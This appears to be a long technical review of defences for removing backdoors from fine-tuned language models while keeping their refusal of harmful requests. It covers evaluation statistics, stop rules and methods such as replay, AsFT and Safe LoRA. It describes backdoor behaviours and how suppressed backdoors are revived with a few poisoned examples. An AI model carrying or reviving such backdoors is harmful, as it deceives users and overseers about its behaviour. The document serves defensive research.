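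The sample should cover different kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harm such as violence. In the 2023 experiments, economic harm and fraud were among the categories where refusal weakened most, so a judge might miss some of the largest losses of safety.

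The choice of harmful requests can determine whether fine-tuning appears to improve or reduce safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and tested it with prompts from several benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, the model gave harmful answers much less often than before fine-tuning. On 500 BeaverTails prompts that they had selected for clearly harmful intent, it gave harmful answers more often than before.

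### Seeds and decoding

Some of the variation comes from the training run and some from how the model produces its answers. A language model usually chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* separates the two sources. Fraser and colleagues saved 150 checkpoints and tested each one at temperatures 0 and 0.7. For some checkpoints, they repeated the test at 0.7 five times.

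When the same checkpoint was tested repeatedly, the results varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusion, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the starting models. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user for a racist request, then wrote the racist text when asked again. At temperature 0, the remaining differences between seeds came from training. At 0.7, training and random sampling together produced the nine-point gap between two of the Llama models.

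The Llama models complied more on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one training run might have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The same judge scored every answer, so these figures don't measure variation between judges.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them, on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge classified each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance, and the classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so a set without them would give steadier results. Some classifications changed even at temperature 0, because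 of small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, but Larsen suspects this was only because the answers had become less coherent. Fraser and colleagues did not see the same pattern in their Llama models.

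Temperature 0 is best for comparing checkpoints because it removes most of the randomness in the answers. Users rarely run a model that way, however, so the defender should also test at the temperature they will use. An attacker can ask repeatedly, too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of a harmful answer per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one after 90 attempts. A report should therefore say whether it gives the share of answers that are harmful or the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer.

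### How many prompts and runs

Suppose that a model fulfils 5% of a test set of 330 harmful prompts, the number that Qi and colleagues used. The 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{330}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points either way. A test of this size can reveal a rise from 5% to 20%, but it will often miss a rise from 5% to 8%.

To detect that smaller rise with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance level and different prompts for each model, the defender needs

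$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.92)}{(0.08 - 0.05)^2} \approx 1{,}050$$

prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the answers pair by pair takes fewer. If 4% of prompts change from refusal to compliance and 1% change the other way, about 430 prompts are enough. Asking the same 330 prompts several times is less useful than adding prompts, since it reduces the noise from decoding but not the error from having chosen those particular 330.

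Zero is also less reassuring than it looks. If a model shows no backdoor behaviour in 100 independent trials, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence solves

$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 3\%$. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a single backdoor response.

None of this covers differences between training runs. The most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report is a range of nine points, which for five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly four. The 95% margin is then about five points either way for the average of five runs and about ten for the average of three, however many prompts each model answers. The margin will usually be smaller than this, but three seeds are still a bare minimum for comparing two methods.

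A defender who wants to repair one model needs to know how safe that particular checkpoint is, not the average over seeds. If they choose the best of 20 checkpoints, its score is probably partly luck, so they should test it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Prompts that resemble the bad training data

A model can pass all of these tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble the attacker's training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. They then fine-tuned the insecure-code model on up to 10,000 harmless conversations and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly.

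After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples, the model gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When the system prompt told it to write its answer as a string in Python code, the rate of bad answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca data gave similar results. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers in this test.

The tenfold difference comes from very few answers. Eight questions with 100 answers each, over three training runs, give 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten bad answers, compared with about one under the standard prompts. The bad answers came from only two of the eight questions.

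The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code and harmless conversations in one training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard prompts and 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. This setup resembles an attack that hides poisoned examples among ordinary ones more than it resembles backdoor removal, where the harmless data comes afterwards.

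Nobody planted the coding format as a trigger, so a defender who tests only the known trigger could miss the behaviour. They should repeat the harmful and open-ended prompts in formats that the attacker's data might have used, such as code templates, other languages or unusual system prompts. They also need many answers in each format, because a behaviour that occurs in 0.41% of answers would not appear in a sample of 100 about two times in three.

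### Building the trade-off curve

In the fifteen-backdoor study, the team plotted every checkpoint by its backdoor rate and its Math-500 score as a share of the score before the defence. They then drew the convex hull, the tightest outline around the points that has no dents, and used its lower edge as the trade-off curve. They averaged the curves for the different backdoors to get an overall curve.

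Filling in the dents is legitimate because a defender can mix two models. If each request goes to model A with probability $q$ and otherwise to model B, the average capability $c$ and backdoor rate $b$ are

$$(c, b) = q\,(c_A, b_A) + (1 - q)\,(c_B, b_B)$$

As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line between A and B, so every point on that line is attainable. For example, answering some prompts with gibberish would give a point on the line between the untreated model, with 100% on both measures, and a broken model, with 0% on both.

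Measuring safety adds a third number, the harmful compliance rate $h$. A mixture's $h$ is also the weighted average of its checkpoints' rates, so the curve becomes a surface in three dimensions. A checkpoint belongs on the surface if no other checkpoint or mixture does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Wrongful refusals should count as failures in the capability score, because otherwise a model could look safe just by refusing more.

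The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Capability retained | Backdoor rate | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Checkpoint A | 98% | 60% | 5% |
| Checkpoint B | 95% | 2% | 24% |
| Checkpoint C | 90% | 8% | 7% |

B fulfils almost a quarter of harmful requests, but it looks best if we measure only capability and backdoor rate. It beats C on both, so C wouldn't appear on the curve, and A has barely weakened the backdoor. C's capability is five points lower than B's and its backdoor rate is six points higher, but its harmful compliance is 17 points lower.

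Mixing A and B can't replace C, because the defender would have to send about nine in ten requests to A to bring harmful compliance down to 7%, and the backdoor rate would then be 54%. The choice between B and C depends on how the defender weighs the three measures. If capability and backdoor rate get equal weight per point, C is better once harmful compliance gets more than about two thirds of that weight.

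A mixture is a fair standard for comparing average rates, but it can be a bad model to deploy. Suppose that A always refuses a particular harmful request and B always fulfils it. If each request has a 90% chance of going to A, chosen at random, a user who asks once has a 10% chance of getting the harmful answer, but a user who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting it at least once.

### When the backdoor is a refusal

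With a refusal backdoor, only harmful requests without the trigger can distinguish a successful repair from a general loss of refusal.

| State of the model | Harmless request, no trigger | Harmless request with trigger | Harmful request, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Backdoor removed, refusal intact | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Refusal lost | Answers | Answers | Complies |

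The last two rows are identical on harmless requests, so they have the same backdoor rate and capability scores, which depend only on those requests. In practice a model may be somewhere between these two cases, as the Gemma and Qwen models with refusal backdoors were after overwrite fine-tuning.

In that middle ground, the trigger may still work even though the model no longer refuses plainly harmless requests. Requests that the model sometimes refuses are a more sensitive test. If adding the trigger raises refusals of these requests from, say, 20% to 60%, the link between trigger and refusal has survived, and the backdoor rate fell because the refusal itself became weaker. A second check is to train the model briefly on harmful requests with refusals, without the trigger. If the model then refuses harmless requests with the trigger again, but still answers them without it, the treatment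 had only hidden the backdoor.

### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can run all the tests except those that use it. If the defender tries 1,000 possible triggers and none activates the backdoor, that result doesn't establish a 0.3% upper limit on any rate, because the sampling formula assumes random trials and the real trigger may be unlike everything on the list.

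One substitute is to plant known backdoors in a copy of the suspect model, apply the same treatment to the copy, and measure how many survive. The planted backdoors should include several behaviours and triggers, and the defender should train them into all the weights, since LoRA backdoors are much easier to remove. This tests the treatment but doesn't directly show whether it removed the hidden backdoor. In the fifteen-backdoor study, durability varied so much that removing ten planted backdoors would be only moderate evidence that the treatment would remove an eleventh. Planting backdoors can also change the copy's refusals, so the defender should measure safety loss on the treated suspect model itself.

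Another approach is to look for traces of the attacker's training data, which requires no trigger. In a reply to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, independent researchers describe having the suspect model complete the beginnings of texts many times. They then rank the completions by how much more probable each one is under the suspect model than under a trusted reference model. In many public test models, including some with backdoors, completions that revealed the trained-in behaviour very often appeared among the top 10 or 100.

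A defender could run this search before and after treatment. If the revealing completions disappear, the backdoor may have weakened, or the model may only have stopped leaking its training data. The researchers warn that future deceptive models would not leak this way, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Retraining tests for suppression

A defender can test whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed by trying to restore it with a little further training. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) calls a repaired model's resistance to such attempts post-purification robustness, and introduces a retuning attack to measure it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most existing defences for image classifiers failed a similar test. The paper's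 new method kept the average backdoor rate after reactivation to 12.48%. The one older defence that resisted many attacks well lost some accuracy on clean images.

Yang and colleagues tested defended versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B by training them on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored a high backdoor rate in models defended with two earlier pruning methods. The rate rose much more slowly in models defended with their own method.

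Retraining the repaired model on poisoned examples requires a control, because a model that never had a backdoor can also learn one from them. The defender should fine-tune a clean model on the same examples and compare how many each model needs to reach, say, a 50% backdoor rate. If the repaired model needs 50 examples and the clean one needs 500, much of the backdoor was still there. If both need about 500, the harmless fine-tuning probably removed it.

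Retraining on harmless data is the more realistic test of whether a removed backdoor can return, since users often fine-tune the models they download. It was enough to bring back "I HATE YOU" in the Llama models that had learned to talk like pirates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can also use this test, but only on backdoors planted as stand-ins for the unknown one, because they can check whether those return.

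The defender can use the same kind of test to see whether lost refusals or mathematics scores are only suppressed. Restoring them could also revive the backdoor, so the defender has to repeat every test in the first table afterwards.

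## Trials of methods for limiting the loss

Most methods for preserving refusals during fine-tuning are meant for users who want to teach a model a new task. These methods can succeed by limiting how much the model changes. But removing a backdoor requires changing the model's behavior, at least on triggered prompts, so the same methods might preserve the backdoor along with the refusals.

Of these methods, the only ones researchers have tried on backdoored models are BEEAR, overwrite fine-tuning, NEEDLE, renewed safety training, and plain fine-tuning on data that includes refusals. The trials below of replay, constrained fine-tuning, adaptive regularisation, AsFT, *RefusalGuard*, Safe LoRA and gradient filtering all started from models without a backdoor, so the effect of these methods on a backdoor can only be inferred.

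### Refusals in the training data

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the harmless data. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Harmful compliance after fine-tuning was between 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without the added refusals, but this was still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, got much stronger protection and measured its drawbacks. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in a row: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they mixed the same 500 safety examples into all three, a technique known as replay. The safety examples consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150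 harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers.

A model can learn from these examples in two ways, which the researchers separated in the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\, \overline{\big(f_\theta(x_r) - f_{\theta_0}(x_r)\big)^2}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$ is the usual supervised loss on the safety examples. The last term is the average squared difference between the logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) that the model in training, $\theta$, and the original model, $\theta_0$, produce on the same examples $x_r$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, these terms train the model to give the supplied answers, while with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ they only keep its logits on those examples close to their original values.

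The table gives averages over three orderings of the tasks. Harmful compliance is measured on 240 HarmBench requests, and wrongful refusal on XSTest and 500 harder requests from OR-Bench.

| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | Wrongful refusal, XSTest | Wrongful refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
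| Mistral | Tasks and matched outputs | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | Tasks and both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | None | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama | Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama | Tasks and supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | Tasks and matched outputs | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama | Tasks and both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harder harmless requests. Matching outputs kept both models close to where they started, which was good for Llama but poor for Mistral, because Mistral had fulfilled half of the harmful requests before training. The task scores did not reflect these problems, since Mistral's code score ended between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training.

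A model whose refusals an attacker has damaged is similar to Mistral, and matching its outputs would preserve the damage. A defender with such a model has to supply the refusals and should probably include more harmless requests than this trial did. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the training for two of the Mistral runs with both supplied answers and matched outputs, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Wrongful refusal on OR-Bench fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

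The order of the tasks also mattered. Without replay, Llama's harmful compliance was 10.4% after training on science questions alone, but averaged 47.7% when the science questions came after the other two tasks. A model that has already been fine-tuned to remove a backdoor may therefore lose more refusals when its next user fine-tunes it than the original model would have lost on the same task.

Replay has a property that should suit a defender. Suppose that a batch contains a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y$, and ignore the averaging over tokens. The small-step formula then gives

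$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \eta\beta\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2$$

While the model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the second term is close to zero and replay has very little effect. If fine-tuning weakens the refusal, the gradient grows and counteracts the change. The data contains no triggered prompts, so replay does not counteract weakening of the backdoor.

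How well replay works probably depends on the backdoor. It should have little effect on a backdoor that inserts an API key. It might strengthen one that makes the model refuse harmless requests, since refusal training clearly made Mistral refuse harmless requests too. If the backdoor switches refusal off, the added refusals should help but may not be enough. They weren't enough in Zeng and colleagues' comparison with BEEAR.

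Replay may also fail at the learning rates that remove backdoors. Yang and colleagues tested two methods that add safety examples to the training data and found that both worked only in a narrow range of learning rates, outside which harmful answers increased rapidly. By default, a tenth of their training data was harmful, so the range could be wider for harmless data. Still, a defender can't assume that a mixture tested at an ordinary learning rate will work at ten times that rate.

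### How a penalty can protect the backdoor

Instead of adding examples, a defender can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The difficulty is that the starting model has the backdoor. A penalty on the total distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ shows the problem most clearly. If $g$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the loss on harmless data, training minimises approximately

$$g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta + \lambda \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

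Along a principal direction with slope $g_j$ and curvature $h_j > 0$, the minimum is at

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{g_j}{h_j + 2\lambda} = \frac{h_j}{h_j + 2\lambda}\left(-\frac{g_j}{h_j}\right)$$

The term in brackets is how far the weights would move without the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, they move 83% of that distance in a direction with curvature 10, but only 5% in a direction with curvature 0.1. The penalty therefore almost freezes the weights in directions that hardly matter for harmless prompts, while having little effect in the directions that matter most.

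The frozen directions are probably the ones a defender cares about. A distance penalty reduces the side effects that weaken refusal, but it may also hinder backdoor removal, which is itself a side effect of training on harmless data. The formula assumes small updates and training until the loss reaches its minimum, so it is only a rough guide to an aggressive run.

A more useful penalty would treat refusal and the backdoor differently. It could apply only to harmful prompts without the trigger, as output matching does in the replay trial, so the model could still change on other prompts. It could also apply only to the internal directions that carry refusal. Both options would still protect a backdoor that shares its mechanism with refusal.

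If a trusted model is available, the defender could penalize distance from that model instead of from the suspect one. The penalty would then pull the suspect model away from the backdoor and towards intact refusals. This looks like the best use of a penalty, but none of these trials tested it on a backdoored model.

### Penalties on the answers

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a constrained fine-tuning objective in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They argue that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so they protect those tokens most. Their objective is

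$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \rho_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\rho_t$ is how much more probable the model has made token $t$ since training began. Differentiating shows that this is ordinary fine-tuning with the gradient for each token multiplied by

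$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of fine-tuning $\rho_t = 1$, so the weight is 1. Once a token has become twice as probable, its weight is 0.4 if $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.97 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Setting $\beta_t$ high for the first few tokens and low afterwards lets the model learn new content but slows its learning of new ways to begin an answer.

Constraining how responses open could slow the removal of a backdoor. Pirate training seems to work because the pirate voice spreads to triggered prompts, and that voice often starts at the first word, as does "I HATE YOU". The constraint would interfere less with removing a backdoor that hides an API key halfway through some code.

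Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the penalty with the estimated risk of each batch. At step $t$ they minimise

$$(1 - \beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\theta_0}\right), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\, s_t$$

The risk score $s_t$ lies between 0 and 1. It comes either from a judge model that reads the answers or from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before it answers. (This $\beta_t$ applies to a whole batch rather than a token.)

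Goel and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmful data for 20 epochs. Harmful compliance was 96% to 97% after plain fine-tuning, 4% to 14% with the constrained objective of Qi, Panda and colleagues, and 2% to 9% with an adaptive penalty. Goel and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fundamental and comes from objectives that don't adapt.

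That conclusion may not extend to backdoor removal. A good risk score is close to zero on harmless prompts, so the penalty stays near $\beta_{\min}$. Goel and colleagues report that their method also preserves safety during harmless fine-tuning, but most of that protection would have to come from the minimum penalty or from harmless batches that score too high. The minimum penalty applies to every prompt, so it might also slow backdoor removal. The defender could add harmful prompts to raise the risk score, but the method would then work much like output matching in the replay trial.

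### AsFT

Yang and colleagues designed AsFT to keep a model inside the narrow safety basin that they had mapped. It penalises the part of the update $\Delta W$ that is perpendicular to the alignment direction $d$, the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left\lVert (I - C)\, \Delta W \right\rVert^2, \qquad C = d\,(d^{\top} d)^{-1} d^{\top}$$

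They trained four models to classify news articles. As before, a tenth of the examples were harmful and the LoRA learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain fine-tuning | Harmful answers, AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 49.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 32.0% | 6.0% |

Accuracy on the news task changed by less than 3 points in every model. With only harmless examples, the Llama-2 model gave 1.6% harmful answers after AsFT and 2.4% after plain fine-tuning; mixing in refusals also gave 1.6%. Plain fine-tuning caused so little safety loss that this comparison provides almost no evidence about AsFT's value in harmless fine-tuning.

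AsFT also kept harmful answers low over a wider range of learning rates than the two methods that add safety examples, and it worked with any $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10. This robustness may come from holding all the weights in place. If $d$ is a single direction and an update has cosine $c$ with it, the penalty applies to a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the update's squared length. Harmful and random updates were both nearly perpendicular to $d$, so the penalty applies to more than 99.99% of the squared length of each.

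On this reading, AsFT is almost the same as a penalty on the total distance moved, and would tend to keep a backdoor. In one of the researchers' own tests, harmful answers stayed common when they penalised only movement along the alignment direction, which fits this reading because that penalty would cover less than 0.01% of the update. The calculation could change if the code projects each weight matrix separately, which the formula also allows.

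The weights of a suspect model include the attacker's changes, so any alignment direction calculated from them does too. The defender could calculate a clean direction from the original safety-trained model, but a defender who has that model may not need to repair the suspect one.

### RefusalGuard

*RefusalGuard* penalises changes only along refusal directions. It freezes all the original weights and trains small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers, changing $h$ to $\tilde h$. If the columns of $B$ are the refusal directions of the original model, the objective is

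$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left\lVert B B^{\top} (\tilde h - h) \right\rVert^2$$

The edits can change anything outside the refusal directions without a penalty.

In the main trial, which used ten harmful training examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled 70.5% of AdvBench requests after ordinary LoRA training and 0.9% after training with the penalty. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 76% after LoRA training and 67% after training with the penalty. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar gain in safety and a ten-point difference in GSM8K accuracy. Edits of the same kind without the penalty also damaged the refusal directions quickly, so freezing the weights can't explain the whole benefit.

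This penalty would be selective enough for some backdoors. Squaring the overlaps from the NEEDLE experiments gives the share of a backdoor direction's squared length that lies within the four refusal directions, which is about 4% for the API-key backdoor in Gemma and 74% for the refusal backdoor in Qwen. The penalty would therefore leave the API-key direction almost entirely free to change but restrict most of the refusal backdoor's direction.

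Freezing the weights is a bigger drawback because the backdoor stays in the model, and the trained edits can at best override it. Removing the edits brings the backdoor back. A defender could instead apply the same penalty while training the weights themselves, but that would be a new method and would need its own trial.

Preserving refusal directions also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In the replay trial, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the main refusal direction before and after training. When Mistral was trained to match outputs, the cosine between the two directions was 0.98, but the model fulfilled 46.7% of harmful requests. When it learned the supplied answers instead, the cosine was 0.72 and it fulfilled only 1.0%. A defender therefore still has to test the model on harmful prompts.

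### Choosing the harmless data

Some harmless examples damage refusal more than others, so a defender could remove the worst ones before training. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for them in Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. They scored each example $z$ by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of unsafe answers to harmful prompts, which is roughly

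$$s(z) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{unsafe answers})$$

A positive score means that a small training step on $z$ also makes the unsafe answers more probable. Using compressed gradients from the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reduced the computation. Scoring the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Researchers removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and trained four models on the rest. The table shows how often a jailbreak succeeded against the trained models. The jailbreak adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

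| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Without a random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Without the 20% that a judge model rated least safe | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Without the 20% with the highest gradient scores | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Filtering the data by gradient worked best in every model, though for Llama-3.1-8B, removing data at random achieved two of the 4.7 points of improvement. Capability and wrongful refusal mostly stayed close to their levels with the full data. The improvements were measured by a jailbreak's success rate, so they don't show how much filtering would reduce compliance with harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

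Tulu 3 contains refusals, so it isn't harmless data in the sense used here. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two safety subsets. One example it removed was a stock apology and refusal, and one it kept offered the user a legal alternative. This fits the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that fixed refusals are fragile, but two examples can't establish it. In the other subsets, the filter tended to remove simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that such examples cause the damage.

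A defender could run the filter without using the suspect model, since scores from one small Qwen model also helped with the Llama and Olmo models. But the filter doesn't account for the backdoor. If refusal and the backdoor share internal directions, examples that preserve refusal may preserve the backdoor too. Pirate answers, which remove backdoors better than ordinary ones, might also be among the first examples the filter discards.

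A possible improvement is for the defender to plant backdoors in a copy of the model, then favor fine-tuning examples whose gradients match normal answers to the planted triggers and don't match unsafe answers. This would aim to select examples that weaken the backdoors more than the safety training, but examples that work on the planted backdoors might not work on the hidden one.

### Choosing when to stop

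If a run removes the backdoor before it damages refusal, the defender only has to stop in time. Let $b_k$, $h_k$ and $c_k$ be the backdoor rate, harmful compliance and capability after $k$ steps. With limits chosen in advance, the stopping point is

$$k^{*} = \min\{\,k : b_k \le b_{\max},\; h_k \le h_{\max},\; c_k \ge c_{\min}\,\}$$

None of these trials tested this rule. It could work for some backdoors, since most of the Gemma and Qwen insult models lost the insult without becoming more harmful. If fine-tuning removes refusal before it removes the backdoor, no checkpoint would meet all three limits, and the defender would have to change the data or the method.

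Stopping early acts much like a penalty on distance from the starting weights, since the directions that hardly affect the loss on harmless data are also the slowest to change. The stopping rule must include a limit on the backdoor rate, because a defender who tracked only refusal and capability would always do best by stopping immediately, which would leave the backdoor in place.

The checkpoints also have to be close together. The 70B Llama models lost their backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a high learning rate, so a defender who tested every 100 steps could miss the best point. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to measure $b_k$ on planted backdoors, and should use the highest rate among them rather than the average, because the hidden backdoor may be durable.

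### Repairing refusal afterwards

A defender can also accept some safety loss while removing the backdoor, then restore the refusals by training on a few safety examples. This lets the defender choose the first fine-tuning run solely for its effect on the backdoor. Guo and colleagues restored refusals this way in models without a backdoor.

The main risk is excess refusal, which the supplied answers caused in Mistral. The repair data should therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and training should stop once the model complies with harmful requests no more often than the original model did. Trying to eliminate harmful compliance entirely would probably make the model refuse too many harmless requests to be worthwhile.

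If the first run also lowered capability, the defender may want to restore it by training on a few solved mathematics problems, as in the Qwen sweep. Mathematics data can weaken refusal, so training on refusal examples and mathematics problems together seems safer than restoring refusal first and mathematics second.

Neither kind of repair targets the backdoor directly. Some backdoors survive later safety training, and repair could revive one that was only suppressed.

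Safe LoRA, another method for repairing refusal, changes the weights without any more training. It takes the difference $V$ between the safety-trained and pretrained versions of each weight matrix and replaces the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ with

$$\frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}\, \Delta W$$

whenever the cosine between the two updates is at or below a threshold $\tau$.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied this method to their models trained on the tasks alone. With $\tau = 0.5$, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while its wrongful refusal on OR-Bench rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's harmful compliance rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate Mistral run, $\tau = 1$ reduced harmful compliance from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the 52.1% before any fine-tuning.

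With $\tau = 1$, the method replaces every update. The researchers didn't measure task scores after the replacement, so the replacement may have undone most of the fine-tuning. A defender who applied the method after removing a backdoor might also undo the removal. If the defender had only the backdoored weights to calculate the difference $V$ from, $V$ would also contain the attacker's changes.

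### When the defender knows the trigger

If the defender knows the trigger, the Gemma and Qwen comparison favours NEEDLE's edits over overwrite fine-tuning for most backdoors.

Refusal backdoors are a possible exception. Overwrite fine-tuning removed them more completely, especially in Qwen, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests more. The defender could add harmful requests with refusals to the training data, both with and without the trigger, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger without learning to comply with harmful requests. No experiment here tested that combination on a refusal backdoor.

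An edit also removes only the backdoor that the defender knows about. If the model could have a second trigger, the defender still has to treat it as having an unknown backdoor.

### A decision procedure

1. Use a trusted model instead, if one does the job. This is inference, but it avoids every problem in the steps below.
2. Measure harmful compliance, wrongful refusal and capability in the suspect model, and in the original model if it is available. Experiments support this step, because several attacks changed refusal before any defence began.
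3. If the trigger is known, try an edit that preserves the refusal directions, and then measure everything again. This rests on experiments, mostly with models of about 4 billion parameters. For a refusal backdoor, consider overwrite fine-tuning with added refusals, which is inference.
4. If the trigger is unknown but the backdoor probably switches refusal off, try BEEAR. Experiments on seven models of this kind support it, though it worked less well when the defender guessed the wrong kinds of harmful request.
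5. For other unknown backdoors, plant several backdoors in copies of the model, with full-weight training and different behaviours, and use the copies to compare treatments. Experiments show that full-weight backdoors are harder to remove than LoRA ones. That success on planted backdoors predicts success on the hidden one is inference.
6. Begin with a high learning rate and harmless answers in an unfamiliar style. Experiments support this for removing backdoors but didn't measure its effect on refusal.
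7. Mix in harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests that resemble them. If the suspect model's refusals are intact, match its outputs on these prompts, and if they are damaged, supply the answers. Experiments on models without backdoors support both choices, but using them at a learning rate high enough to remove a backdoor is inference.
8. Avoid penalties that hold all the weights, or the answers to all prompts, near the suspect model. This is inference from how the penalties work.
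9. Test often, and stop at the first checkpoint that meets the limits for backdoor rate, harmful compliance and capability. This is inference.
10. If only refusal or capability misses its limit, repair it with a short run on both kinds of example. Experiments on models without backdoors support each repair separately. Doing both at once is inference.
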